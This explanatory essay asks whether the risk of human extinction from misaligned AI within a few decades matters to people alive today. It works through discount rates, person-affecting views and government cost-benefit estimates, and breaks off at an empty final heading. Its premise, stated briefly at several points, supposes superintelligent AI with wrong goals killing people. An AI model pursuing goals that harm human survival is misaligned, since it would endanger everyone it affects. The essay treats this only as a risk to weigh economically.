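# Does the risk of extinction from unfriendly AI within a few decades matter to people alive today?

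## What the question asks and how discounting works

Unfriendly AI is an older term for a powerful artificial intelligence whose goals conflict with human survival. Researchers now more often call it misaligned AI. The worry is that people may build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, before they know how to give it goals that are safe for humans. Bostrom (2026) reports in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think this would almost certainly lead to human extinction, and that they want nations to ban advanced AI. Others think the risk is much smaller but still too large to accept.

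A person can accept that the danger is real and still be unconcerned. Suppose extinction is about forty years away, roughly when experts surveyed in the 2010s expected powerful machine intelligence (AI that at least matches people at nearly all intellectual work). Someone who is fifty today will probably have died by then. Why should that person, or anyone else alive today, give up anything now because of the risk?

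The challenge combines three questions, which can have different answers for the same person. Does a death count for less because it comes in forty years rather than tomorrow? Will the person still be alive, with some life left to lose, when the event happens? And does it matter to people now alive what happens after they die? A healthy ten-year-old will very probably be alive in forty years, so the child can't dismiss the risk by expecting to die first. A woman of eighty almost certainly can, whatever her view about discounting. If extinction matters to her, it is because of her grandchildren or other things she cares about that need people to continue them.

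Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, built a small economic model that shows why survival and concern for others need separate treatment. In the model, each person has a constant yearly chance *m* of dying from ordinary causes, humanity has a constant yearly chance *M* of going extinct, and people have no other reason to be impatient. A purely selfish person multiplies the value of next year's consumption by (1 − *m*)(1 − *M*), the chance of living to enjoy it, so extinction counts as just another way to die. For someone who cares about their whole family line, *m* drops out if births exactly replace deaths, leaving only (1 − *M*), because children replace people who die of ordinary causes but cannot do so after extinction. Two people can therefore agree on every probability and still disagree about how much extinction adds to the ordinary prospect of dying.

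### The reasons for discounting

To discount is to give a future benefit or harm less weight than the same benefit or harm today. Greaves, in *Discounting for climate change*, defines the weight through a trade: how much consumption is it worth giving up now to gain one unit at some later date? If the most it is worth giving up is 74 pence for a pound's worth in ten years, the ten-year discount weight is 74 per cent. (Economists call this the discount factor.) The discount rate is the speed at which the weight falls. At a constant yearly rate *r*, the weight after *t* years is

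1 / (1 + *r*)^*t*

so a rate of 3 per cent leaves 97 per cent of the full weight after one year and 94 per cent after two. People arrive at such a rate for quite different reasons, though, and several of those reasons have little to do with death.

Pure time preference means caring less about something only because it comes later. Someone with this preference minds a painful operation next year less than the same operation tomorrow, even when both are equally certain. People have long disputed whether anyone ought to reason this way, but governments adopt low rates for it. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), the guidance British officials use to compare costs and benefits that fall in different years, cites plausible values between 0 and 1 per cent a year and uses 0.5. At that rate, a harm forty years away has 82 per cent of the weight it would have today.

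Doubt about whether a predicted event will happen belongs in its probability, as a number such as 10 per cent, and should not be counted again in the discount rate. Predictions about the far future often fail, but the philosopher Derek Parfit (1981) pointed out in *An Attack on the Social Discount Rate* that using the discount rate to account for this confuses two claims: that a prediction about the further future is less likely to be right, and that an event matters less even if the prediction is right. The first does not support the second. Doubt also doesn't grow by a fixed percentage each year. In the case of unfriendly AI, the chance that somebody has built it by a given date can only rise as the date moves further out.

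Economists often raise the discount rate to allow for the chance that nobody will be around to receive a future benefit. Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of the economics of climate change used 0.1 per cent a year for this. Beard and Kaczmarek, in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*, accept the practice for background risk, but not for any part of the risk that depends on the choice under consideration. Without that restriction, the reasoning would be circular, because a higher chance of extinction by AI would raise the discount rate and so make that extinction seem to matter less.

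Growiec and Prettner think something like this circle may operate in real life. In their model, people who come to believe extinction is more likely grow more impatient and so less willing to invest in preventing it, unless they are convinced that a particular measure would reduce the risk. That may be a fair prediction of behaviour, but it is a poor reason for indifference, because anyone who asks whether to pay for prevention already has such a measure in mind.

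A third reason to prefer good things early is that one might not live to enjoy them later. Beard and Kaczmarek note that on the strictest person-affecting view, which counts only people now alive, the appropriate yearly discount rate would be the general death rate, about 0.8 per cent in 2021. But this reason depends on who will still be alive, not on lateness as such. It also applies far more strongly to an eighty-year-old than to a child, whereas a single discount rate treats them alike.

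The last of the main reasons is rising wealth, and in practice it often contributes the most. The standard expression for it goes back to the Cambridge philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey, who worked out in 1928 how much a society ought to save:

*r* = *δ* + *ηg*

Here *δ* is pure time preference, *g* is the yearly growth of consumption per head, and *η* measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people grow richer. If *η* is 1, a person who becomes twice as rich benefits half as much from an extra pound; if *η* is 2, they benefit a quarter as much. If consumption grows by 2 per cent a year for forty years, people end up about 2.2 times as rich. With *η* at 1, an extra pound is then worth about 45 per cent of what it is worth today, even if *δ* is zero.

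That is a sound reason for discounting pounds, but it does not directly justify discounting lives, since a richer person does not lose less by dying. Greaves breaks down two well-known discount rates from climate economics. William Nordhaus's 2008 rate of 5 per cent consists of 1 point of pure time preference and 4 points of wealth effect (*η* of 2 times growth of 2 per cent). Stern's rate of 1.4 per cent consists of 0.1 points of pure time preference and 1.3 points of wealth effect. Removing the wealth effect from Nordhaus's rate raises the weight given to a harm forty years away from 14 per cent to 67 per cent.

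HM Treasury makes this subtraction. Its standard discount rate of 3.5 per cent is the sum of 0.5 for pure time preference, 1 for "catastrophic risk" and 2 for rising wealth. For effects on health and life it drops the 2 and uses 1.5 per cent, reasoning that an extra year of life brings no less welfare as incomes rise. Both rates fall slightly after thirty years because the inputs are uncertain that far ahead. At forty years, ordinary costs and benefits get 27 per cent of the weight they would have today, and effects on health and life get 56 per cent.

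This separate treatment has critics, though they object mostly to the accounting method. Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent report that HM Treasury commissioned, recommend a single rate of 3 per cent for nearly everything. They would first convert health into money, year by year, at a value that rises over time. They observe that if this value rises by 2 per cent a year, the switch makes no material difference under the present guidance, because discounting the money at 3.5 per cent is nearly the same as discounting the life-years at 1.5 per cent. The wealth effect can therefore apply to lives through the money value placed on them, but the rise in that value then cancels it.

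Parfit also responds to a common argument for discounting based on investment. Money set aside today earns a return, so compensating for a harm in twenty years costs less now than compensating for the same harm next year. Parfit accepts this but replies that the later harm is no smaller, and that the argument fails whenever nobody will actually pay the compensation. After extinction, nobody would be left to receive it.

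### What the weights come to

The table shows how much of its full weight a harm keeps at four constant discount rates. The lowest rate is the top of HM Treasury's range for pure time preference, and Bostrom uses 3 per cent as a medium rate. As noted above, most of Nordhaus's 5 per cent comes from the wealth effect. The 7 per cent is a rate for discounting money from 2003 US government guidance, which, Freeman and Groom report, based it on the average pre-tax return on private capital.

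| Discount rate | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years | 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 91% | 82% | 67% |
| 3% | 86% | 74% | 55% | 31% |
| 5% | 78% | 61% | 38% | 14% |
| 7% | 71% | 51% | 26% | 7% |

An event forty years away keeps 67 per cent of its weight at a discount rate of 1 per cent but only 7 per cent at a rate of 7 per cent, a tenfold difference. For an event five years away, the weights are 95 and 71 per cent, so someone who discounts at the higher rate has nearly as much reason for concern as someone who discounts at the lower one. An argument for indifference based on discounting therefore depends heavily on the event being far away.

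At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, an event forty years away has a weight of 0.31. An illustrative 10 per cent chance of extinction in forty years therefore counts as much as about a 3 per cent chance today (0.10 × 0.31 ≈ 0.03). That is nearly four times the average person's chance of dying from any cause in a year, based on the death rate that Beard and Kaczmarek give. At a discount rate of 1 per cent, the equivalent chance today is close to 7 per cent, and at 7 per cent it is about two-thirds of 1 per cent. Only a rate above 12 per cent a year would bring it below one in a thousand. People sometimes show such rates in experiments, but no government applies them to lives.

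### Counting mortality once

The sum just given leaves out the chance that a particular person will die of something else within the forty years. One can include it either by adding the yearly chance of death to the discount rate or by multiplying the result by the chance of still being alive. Doing both counts the same deaths twice. Bostrom's model tracks mortality separately, so his discount rate reflects only pure time preference.

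Suppose someone discounts at 2 per cent a year out of impatience and also faces a 1 per cent chance of dying each year. After forty years, impatience leaves 45 per cent of a harm's weight, and the person has a 67 per cent chance of being alive, so the harm keeps about 30 per cent of its weight. Adding the two rates to make 3 per cent gives almost the same answer, 31 per cent. But multiplying that 31 per cent by the chance of being alive counts the risk of death twice and leaves just over 20 per cent, which is about a third too low.

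The mistake is easy to make because it is not always clear what went into a published rate. Freeman and Groom traced the 1 per cent for catastrophic risk in the British rate back to its introduction in 2003 and found that it rested on four papers. Three estimated personal mortality, and one of these used the average death rate for 1975, 1.18 per cent. The fourth used the perceived risk of the end of mankind within a hundred years. HM Treasury now describes the 1 per cent as an allowance for unpredictable risks such as natural disasters, but the number has never changed. It makes up two-thirds of the 1.5 per cent rate for health and life.

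Anyone who used that 1.5 per cent health rate to weigh extinction by AI, and also allowed for the people who will have died by then, would be counting mortality twice. To the extent that the 1 per cent reflects the fourth paper, they would also be treating the risk of extinction as a reason to care less about extinction. Freeman and Groom recommend leaving individual mortality out of the rate altogether and handling catastrophic risks explicitly. That leaves only the 0.5 per cent for pure time preference, which raises the weight at forty years from 56 per cent to 82 per cent.

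## The view that the risk matters because it threatens people now alive

Many arguments for preventing human extinction appeal to the enormous number of people who might live in the future. They rely on longtermism, the view that protecting future generations should be a key moral priority, so they are unlikely to persuade anyone who doubts it. In *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2022) argued that worry about AI does not depend on longtermism. He cited a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra of a 10 per cent chance that transformative AI (roughly, AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did) would arrive by 2031, and a 50 per cent chance that it would arrive by 2052. He wrote that, on this timeline, AI with the wrong goals "might kill you and everyone you know" if you are under about fifty.

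Alexander also thought that longtermism rarely changes what one should do in practice. To show a case in which it would, he had to invent a choice unlike almost any real one. Suppose you can either lift a billion people out of poverty for certain, or take a 1 per cent chance of preventing a war that would kill all ten billion people on Earth. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, each option is worth a hundred million lives to someone who counts only the living. Counting later generations breaks the tie in favour of trying to prevent the war.

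Neel Nanda, who works on AI safety, argued to the effective altruism movement in *Simplify EA Pitches to “Holy Shit, X-Risk”* that a 1 per cent chance of AI causing extinction within one's own lifetime is enough to make preventing it a priority under most reasonable moral views. He put the chance at 10 to 20 per cent. He gives people in the distant future much less weight than people alive now and has some sympathy for person-affecting views, but found that this made almost no difference to what he should work on.

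The philosopher William MacAskill, replying to Alexander, agreed that a sane world would do far more about such risks even if everyone cared only about the next twenty years. But he objected that support won by appealing to people's own survival depends on the danger seeming near. If AI progress slowed and the near-term danger came to look small, people who had joined out of fear for their own lives would have no reason to stay in the movement. The argument itself also weakens as the danger recedes.

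### AI compared with other causes of death

*My Most Likely Reason to Die Young is AI X-Risk*, by the pseudonymous AISafetyIsNotLongtermist (2022), estimates the danger to a 23-year-old man in Britain. It combines Cotra's probabilities for the arrival of artificial general intelligence in each year, British mortality tables, and the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's estimate that such an AI, once built, has a 7.9 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe. On these figures, the man has a 3.7 per cent chance of dying because of AI within thirty years and a 5.3 per cent chance of dying from anything else. If he does die in that time, there is a 41 per cent chance that AI is the cause.

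Both inputs to the AI figure are speculative. Carlsmith's estimate is for existential catastrophe, which includes outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose control of their future, so the chance of dying should be somewhat lower.

A commenter called nostalgebraist pointed out that the calculation also counted AI as killing some people who would already have died of something else. Correcting this mistake lowers the 41 per cent only a little. But nostalgebraist also argued that the number should not persuade anyone. Young people seldom die, so the few things that do kill them account for a large share of their deaths. The same method could make buses look more alarming than Alzheimer's disease. The share of deaths before 2052 is the right measure only if life after 2052 has no value.

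AISafetyIsNotLongtermist replied that an early death takes more from a person. Someone who avoids Alzheimer's will soon die of something else, whereas a young man who avoids a bus may have sixty years ahead of him. That is right, but it is a reason to count the years lost rather than use the 41 per cent figure. If death from AI would shorten the man's life by forty years on average, a 3.7 per cent chance of it reduces his life expectancy by about a year and a half (0.037 × 40). This is a large loss for a single cause, and the estimate does not depend on where one draws the line between young and old.

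Even so, AISafetyIsNotLongtermist doubted that self-interest alone could justify working on AI safety, because one person's efforts barely change the risk. The same is true of climate change, and in both cases it makes sense for a government to pay for protection on everyone's behalf.

### A cost-benefit test for governments

American agencies already use cost-benefit analysis to decide which road safety and pollution rules are worth their cost. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley applied the same test to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI.

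Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. They take their probabilities for the next hundred years from the philosopher Toby Ord: 10 per cent for AI, 3 per cent for engineered pandemics and 5 per cent for full-scale nuclear war. If the risks are independent, the combined probability is about 17 per cent, or about 1.85 per cent per decade if the risk is constant. Since the world has fewer than nine billion people, at least five in nine would die. The average American therefore has about a 1 per cent chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying on the roads. Constant risk is a convenient assumption, and Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that the most dangerous period for AI may be more than a decade away.

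They then consider a package of measures, including vaccine research, monitoring waste water for new germs, arms control and AI safety research. They estimate that it would cost less than $400 billion over ten years and assume that it would lower the chance of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. They cannot measure this effect, but they argue that the assumption is modest, because the package would have to prevent a catastrophe in only one out of a thousand worlds like ours.

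To compare lives with dollars they use the value of a statistical life. If 100,000 people would each pay $70 to lower their risk of dying by 1 in 100,000, then together they would pay $7 million to prevent, on average, one death. Researchers estimate such sums from surveys, from what people spend on things like bike helmets, and from the extra pay that dangerous jobs command. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range that began at about $7 million. Shulman and Thornley take the bottom of the range. For 330 million Americans, the benefit is then

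0.1% × 5/9 × 330 million ≈ 181,500 lives

181,500 × $7 million ≈ $1.27 trillion

Finally, they discount the benefit at 7 per cent a year, the highest rate in US guidance, assuming that the government pays the whole cost at once and receives the whole benefit ten years later. Dividing $1.27 trillion by 1.07^10 leaves $646 billion, well above the $400 billion cost. About 80 per cent of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive, and their share alone comes to $517 billion.

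Most of these choices bias the estimate against the conclusion. With the assumptions Shulman and Thornley consider more reasonable (a reduction of 0.5 points, $11.8 million per life and a 3 per cent discount rate), the benefits are more than twenty times the cost. The AI part of the package would cost no more than $10 billion, and on the cautious values it would pay for itself if it lowered the risk by about 1 in 65,000. One can doubt that spending on AI safety would achieve even that, but this is a doubt about whether the research works and has nothing to do with future generations.

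However, the result depends a good deal on the ten-year wait. If the same catastrophe were forty years away, a 7 per cent discount rate would shrink the $1.27 trillion to $85 billion, and the package would fail badly. At 3 per cent the benefit would be $390 billion, and the package would only just fail. With the more reasonable assumptions the package would still be worth about eight times its cost, though far less of the benefit would go to people alive today.

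### Weighing consumption against safety

The economist Charles Jones asked in an earlier paper whether AI's benefits could justify its dangers. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), he assumes that people will build the technology, and gives future generations no weight in the main calculation. He begins by comparing AI with Covid-19. Americans gave up nearly 4 per cent of a year's output in response to a disease that killed about 0.3 per cent of those it threatened, and many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large.

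The model contains a single decision. People have an income, which they divide between consumption *c* now and spending *x* on safety. At the end of the period, ten years in the main version, humanity goes extinct with probability *δ*(*x*), which falls as *x* rises. If extinction does not happen, people enjoy the rest of their lives, which are worth *V*. They choose *x* to make the following as large as possible:

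*u*(*c*) + (1 − *δ*(*x*)) × *βV*

Here *u*(*c*) is the satisfaction they get from consumption, and *β* discounts the future at 1 per cent a year. At the best choice, one more dollar for safety would add exactly as much in expected future life as it takes away in present consumption. If *s* is the share of income that goes to safety, this condition becomes

*s* / (1 − *s*) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

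Effectiveness means the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent. The value of life is the worth of a person's remaining years as a multiple of that person's annual consumption. American agencies value a life at about $10 million and the average American consumes about $56,000 a year, so the multiple is about 180. Jones then assumes an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1 per cent, both of which he regards as low.

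0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

The left-hand side of the condition is nearly equal to *s* when *s* is small, so this suggests spending about 1.8 per cent of GDP.

Jones's full calculation depends on how quickly the returns to spending diminish. He assumes that half of the 1 per cent risk cannot be removed. He also assumes that spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part, bringing the total risk down to 0.75 per cent, and that spending a second year's GDP would remove half of what was left of that part. With these values, the best choice is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years. Changing one assumption at a time gives the following results.

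| Change from the main version | Best yearly spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP eliminates a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| Danger comes after 5 years | 16.9% |
| Danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

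Since nobody knows the true values, Jones also ran ten million simulations that drew them at random, with risks between 0 and 2 per cent and waits between five and twenty years. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP. In a third of the simulations it was zero, either because the risk was tiny or because money did little to reduce it. In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones recommended spending at least 1 per cent of American GDP, or more than $310 billion a year, and said that the right amount was far above current spending.

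The larger percentages are hard to reconcile with the model's own value of life. Spending 15.8 per cent of income for ten years costs more than a year and a half's income, or about $88,000 per person if income equals the $56,000 that people consume. This spending reduces the risk of extinction from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent. Jones values the life a typical American has left after a ten-year wait at $7.5 million. Someone who values their life at that rate would pay at most about $25,000 to reduce the risk by a third of a percentage point, far less than $88,000.

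The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. The value of life is measured in years of consumption, and the spending lasts for ten years, but the equation counts only one year of reduced consumption. If all ten are counted, the best level of spending in the main version is zero, and it becomes positive only when the risk is somewhat above 2 per cent. Jones cites a survey in which AI researchers gave a median of 5 or 10 per cent, depending on how the question was worded. At 5 per cent, the best level in the corrected model is about 8 per cent of GDP a year. The rough figure of 1.8 per cent becomes the total for the decade, or 0.18 per cent a year, which is still about $56 billion a year for the United States.

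So the 15.8 and 8.1 per cent figures are much too high for the risks Jones assumed. This doesn't affect the simpler point he starts from, that someone who values their life at $10 million should be willing to pay $100,000 to escape a 1 per cent chance of losing it. That is more than a year's output per person. Whether the spending is worthwhile depends on how much it reduces the risk, and the assumption that an entire year's GDP would reduce it by only a quarter of a percentage point is pessimistic.

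### Moving the danger forty years away

Jones puts the indifferent person's argument in mathematical form by subtracting the wait before the danger from the years people have left to live. His typical American is forty and has forty years left, worth $10 million. If the danger comes in ten years, thirty of those years are at stake, and if it comes in twenty, only twenty are. If it comes in forty, none are, and the best amount to spend is zero, however likely extinction is and however little it would cost to prevent.

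But it is true only of the typical American, and many people are much younger. A girl who is ten today will be fifty in forty years, the same age the 40-year-old will be in ten, so each would lose thirty years of life. The model values their losses differently only because it applies a discount of 1 per cent a year, which makes the girl's loss worth about $5 million today and the 40-year-old's about $6.8 million.

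Treating the population as one average person therefore leaves out most of what is at stake. Suppose that ages are spread evenly from zero to eighty and that everyone dies at eighty. If extinction came in forty years, people now over forty would lose nothing and those now under forty would lose an average of twenty years each, so the average loss would be ten years. But a person of average age, forty, would lose nothing. With Jones's value of life and his discount rate, ten years are worth about $1.7 million today. Removing a 1 per cent risk of extinction forty years from now would then be worth about $17,000 to the average American, compared with nearly $70,000 if the danger were ten years away. People now alive have about a quarter as much at stake at the longer horizon, and nearly all of the loss would fall on the young.

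Growiec and Prettner's other model separated selfish people from those who care about their family line. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), they instead model a benevolent planner choosing for society as a whole, and find that concern about extinction extends much further into the future. The planner would give up 70 per cent or more of each year's consumption to remove a 10 per cent risk of immediate extinction, and a large share to avoid extinction a hundred years away, especially if patient. But the planner weighs an indefinite and very prosperous future. Hardly anyone now alive will be here in a hundred years, so the result for distant extinction cannot rest on their survival.

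### Cheaper ways of saving lives

Leaving out future generations weakens the argument. If extinction is bad only because of the people it kills, then preventing it has to compete with malaria nets and vaccines, which also prevent deaths and are backed by far better evidence.

Lewis (2018), in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, made a first estimate of the cost of saving a year of life by reducing extinction risk. There were then 7.6 billion people, with an average age of 38 and a life expectancy of 70.5 years, so extinction would have taken about 32.5 years from each person on average, or 247 billion years in all. Lewis assumed that the chance of extinction over the century was 1 per cent, spread evenly, and that $1 billion would lower one year's risk from 0.01 per cent to 0.0099 per cent. Allowing for uncertainty in these inputs, he put the cost at between $1,500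 and $26,000 for each year of life saved, with a mean of $9,200. That is better value than much of the extra health spending in rich countries, but much worse than the best programmes in poor ones.

Alexander calculated that a one-in-a-million chance of preventing the apocalypse is worth about 7,000 lives, and that the charities recommended by GiveWell, which looks for the cheapest ways of saving lives, could save that many for $30 million. That is about $4,300 a life, or roughly $70 per year of life if each person saved is a young child with sixty years left to live. Lewis's mean is over a hundred times higher.

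Much of this result comes from the assumed level of risk. If the danger from AI is 10 per cent over the century, as Ord thinks, and $1 billion still removes a hundredth of one year's share of that risk, the cost falls to about $900 per year of life. The comparison would favour preventing extinction only if extinction were both more likely and easier to prevent. Lewis thought that people who believe both might find their best opportunities in this work. Alexander guessed that $30 million could buy much more than a one-in-a-million reduction in risk, but did not estimate how much more.

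To make the estimates comparable, the table shows the cost each implies for lowering the risk by one in a million. Shulman and Thornley's figures cover all three catastrophes they consider, while the others concern extinction.

| Estimate | Cost of a one-in-a-million reduction |
|---|---|
| Alexander, price at which charities do equally well | $30 million |
| Shulman and Thornley, their best estimate | $80 million |
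| Shulman and Thornley, cautious estimate | $400 million |
| Lewis | $1 billion |
| Jones, main version | about $12 billion |

None of these prices is based on measured results of safety work, and the highest is 400 times the lowest. A donor who wants to save as many people now alive as possible, wherever they live, should prefer the charities at any price above $30 million. An American government that counts only its own living citizens could justify paying far more. Assuming the same even spread of ages as before, a one-in-a-million reduction is worth about $2.3 billion to those citizens if extinction would come in ten years, and about $550 million if it would come in forty. At ten years, every price in the table except the last is worth paying. At forty, Lewis's price is also too high, but both of Shulman and Thornley's are still acceptable.

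The charities' advantage is also about where donors' money will save the most strangers, which is not what an indifferent person is asking. Extinction could still be a large danger to the people it threatens, and a 20-year-old in Chicago cannot reduce her own risk of dying from AI by buying malaria nets for someone else.

Timing also affects Lewis's estimate. On a view that counts only people who exist now, the same $1 billion achieves less if the extinction it helps prevent would happen ten years later, because some of those people will have died by then and people born since do not count. The investment is worse still if the risk is low now and higher later, which he thought plausible. Other person-affecting views also count anyone who will exist whatever we choose. On those views, setting a bomb to go off in a thousand years harms the people it will kill, and extinction in forty years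 harms children who are not yet born.

A separate difficulty is deciding how much to spend. A package that is worthwhile as a whole may contain parts that are not. If $400 billion buys $646 billion of benefits, the first $100 billion may provide most of them and the last $100 billion may be wasted. Shulman and Thornley give an example in which an engineered germ has a 10 per cent chance of escaping and, if it escapes, a 10 per cent chance of destroying civilisation, so the total risk is 1 per cent. Safer laboratories would halve the first chance, and early detection would halve the second. Either measure alone removes half a percentage point of risk, but whichever comes second removes only a quarter of a point for the same money.

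They accept that governments should stop when the next measure would cost more than the lives it is expected to save are worth. Smaller countries reach that point sooner. A country with a fifth of America's population, such as Britain, would get about a fifth of the benefit from the same package, or roughly $130 billion on the cautious figures. It could not justify paying for the whole package, but several countries could justify sharing the bill. Jones's condition addresses the stopping point directly by comparing the cost of one more dollar of spending with the additional safety it buys.

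Spending on refuges, in which a small group could survive a catastrophe and later rebuild, would nearly always fall beyond that point. Refuges might do a great deal to prevent permanent extinction, but they would save very few of the people alive today, who would have to pay for them out of concern for those who come later. If Americans were willing to give an average of $5 a year each, that would raise $1.65 billion a year, which Shulman and Thornley think is enough to build extensive refuges.

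## Whether a later death counts for less

At a discount rate of 7 per cent, Shulman and Thornley's package of safety measures is worth its cost if the catastrophe is ten years away, but not if it is forty years away. Without discounting, the delay would matter only because some people would die of other causes first. Philosophers and economists have argued for well over a century about whether deaths should be discounted at all. They disagree partly about time and partly about whose preferences a decision should follow.

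### The case for discounting

The economist Robin Hanson defended discounting in *For Discount Rates*, a 2008 post on the blog Overcoming Bias. He imagines a billionaire who builds an asteroid deflector and at first protects every place on Earth equally. The billionaire then publishes the cost of adding or removing a unit of protection at each place. Rich, crowded cities towards the poles offer to pay more than the cost of extra protection. Poor, empty districts near the equator ask for less protection and a share of the money saved. Each trade benefits the people who ask for it and frees money to help others, so a generous billionaire accepts these trades and ends up protecting some places far more than others.

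Hanson then imagines a "disaster deflector" that protects people in different years, rather than different places, from harms such as global warming or "rampaging robots". People forty years from now cannot bargain with a donor today, but the donor can invest money for them. If they would rather have the proceeds than the protection, investing helps them more. If they would rather have the protection, the donor should persuade others who are already investing for them to pay for it instead. Once no such trades remain, the protection for each year matches what people in that year would pay for it, discounted at the market rate of return. On this view, the discount reflects the option of investing the money for later people instead, and does not imply that they matter less.

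Hanson also uses interest rates to infer how much people care about those who will live in the distant future. At 2 per cent a year, money invested for 12,000 years would be worth a googol (1 followed by a hundred zeros) times the original sum, even after allowing for a 999 in 1,000 chance that nobody ever receives it. If people cared even slightly about anyone so distant, they would be saving eagerly for them, and that saving would have pushed returns down. Hanson concludes that almost nobody cares, and that someone acting for a group should not assume its members do.

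Other economists reach a similar position more directly. Beard and Kaczmarek describe the "positivist" approach, on which the long-term interest rate reveals the time preference of the marginal saver, someone who finds saving and borrowing equally attractive. On this view, a government that chooses on people's behalf should use the preference they actually have, whether or not a philosopher could defend it. Rizzo and Whitman, in *Escaping Paternalism Book Club*, point out that neither conventional nor behavioural economists regard caring less about the future as irrational. They object to doing so at an inconsistent rate. *Rational Discounting for Regulatory Analysis* applies this demand for consistency to policy, and criticises commentators who start by asking how much lower the rate should be for future generations.

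There is a practical reason to discount lives and money at the same rate. Suppose an official discounts money at 5 per cent a year but gives lives full weight whenever they are saved. If the cost of saving a life stayed the same, a sum that would save one life today could be invested to save seven in forty years, and still more in fifty. By this reasoning, the official should keep waiting and never save anyone.

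The economist Kenneth Arrow made a similar argument about generations, which Beard and Kaczmarek think is perhaps the most widely cited defence of pure time preference. He considered an investment that only the first generation can make and that yields a small return in every later period for ever. Without time preference, almost any sacrifice by the first generation would be justified, because the endless small gains would outweigh it. Arrow called this an "incredible and unacceptable strain" on people in the present.

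Frank Ramsey, whose discount rate formula appeared earlier, expressed the same attitude about the end of life on Earth. In a 1925 talk he said that the world would eventually cool and everything would die, but that this was so far off that "its present value at compound interest is almost nothing".

Hanson's scheme fits extinction badly, however. The people near the equator could take money instead of protection because they would still be alive to spend it, but people killed in a catastrophe cannot spend an investment. The official who waits has the same problem if the catastrophe comes first. Part of Hanson's rule still applies: we can ask how much people in forty years would pay to avoid being killed, and discount that amount at the market rate. They would pay more than people today because they would be richer. If the value of a life is $10 million now and rises by 2 per cent a year,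 it will be about $22 million in forty years. At a market return of 5 per cent, that is worth about $3.1 million today. So even under Hanson's rule, a death in forty years counts for nearly a third as much as a death today.

### The case for temporal neutrality

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick held that, from an impartial point of view, when people live cannot affect the value of their happiness. He thought later people count as much as our contemporaries, except to the extent that we are less certain of affecting them. Ramsey agreed in his 1928 paper on saving. He called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on "weakness of the imagination". Beard and Kaczmarek explain that he kept pure time preference in his formulas because people do have it, and a theory of what they will save has to allow for that.

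In *Against the Social Discount Rate* (1992), Tyler Cowen and Derek Parfit argued that economists' reasons for discounting money do not apply to human welfare. Cowen has also replied to the argument that we should discount the future because it is risky. He says that risk may hardly increase beyond some point, but a discount rate keeps compounding. He adds that people try to make the world less risky because they care about future tragedies, so discounting for risk supports concern for the distant future.

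Hanson was replying to Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Against Discount Rates* (2008). Yudkowsky compared pure time preference to racial discrimination. He saw no reason why clean water for a poor family in 2008 should be 5 per cent more important than clean water for a similar family in 2009. If a harm loses 5 per cent of its weight for each year of delay, the torture of one person today outweighs the torture of 168 people a century later.

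Yudkowsky then applied the same rate to the past. The Roman authorities burned the philosopher Giordano Bruno at the stake in 1600. Someone who discounted at 5 per cent a year should have been willing to burn more than 1.2 billion people alive in 2008 to save him. Yudkowsky suspected that discounting seems reasonable only because the people doing it give the most weight to their own time.

Hanson answered that people show little concern for the past either. Some of the dead wanted to be remembered and revered, and the living could do that but mostly don't. So people may care most about the present and less about both the past and the future. This explains why nobody would accept the trade for Bruno. But it describes how people feel, and Yudkowsky asked whether they are right to treat others that way.

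The argument from absurd ratios is strongest over centuries. According to *Chasing Infinities*, at a 5 per cent discount rate, saving ten lives today is worth as much as saving 34 in twenty-five years, 1,315 in a hundred, or about 393 billion in five hundred years, which is nearly fifty times the world's present population.

At forty years, by contrast, one life today is worth seven later ones at a discount rate of 5 per cent, a little over three at 3 per cent, and one and a half at 1 per cent. One can find the five-hundred-year figure absurd and still accept any of these. Letting the rate fall for very distant dates removes the absurdity without changing the weight at forty years. Ramsey's remark about the cooling world also depends on the event being far off, since a weight takes about 140 years to fall to a thousandth at 5 per cent, and nearly 700 at 1 per cent.

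Still, a ratio of seven to one looks bad in a direct choice. Suppose a safety inspector can afford to repair only one of two corroding chemical tanks. The first will kill one person next year. The second will kill six people in forty years, and nobody will have another chance to repair it. With a pure time preference of 5 per cent, the six later deaths count as only 0.85 of a death today, so the inspector should repair the first tank, but few people would agree. At 1 per cent they count as four, so the inspector should repair the second. Over forty years, then, the argument from ratios still counts against high rates of pure time preference, but it has little force against low ones.

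Arrow's argument also weakens, because it relied on an endless series of gains. An investment that pays 5 per cent a year for forty years and then stops returns two units in total for each one given up. Someone completely neutral about time would keep making sacrifices for it only until giving up another unit hurt twice as much as a later unit would help. That may be demanding, but it falls far short of giving up nearly everything.

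*The discount rate is not zero* uses a different kind of discounting, which also has large effects only over long periods. The essay rejects time preference but discounts future lives for the chance that humanity will not survive to see them, which it puts at about 1 in 10,000 a year in the long run. This reduces humanity's expected future to about 8,200 years. Over forty years, the same rate reduces the weight given to a life by less than half of one per cent.

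### One's own future and other people's deaths

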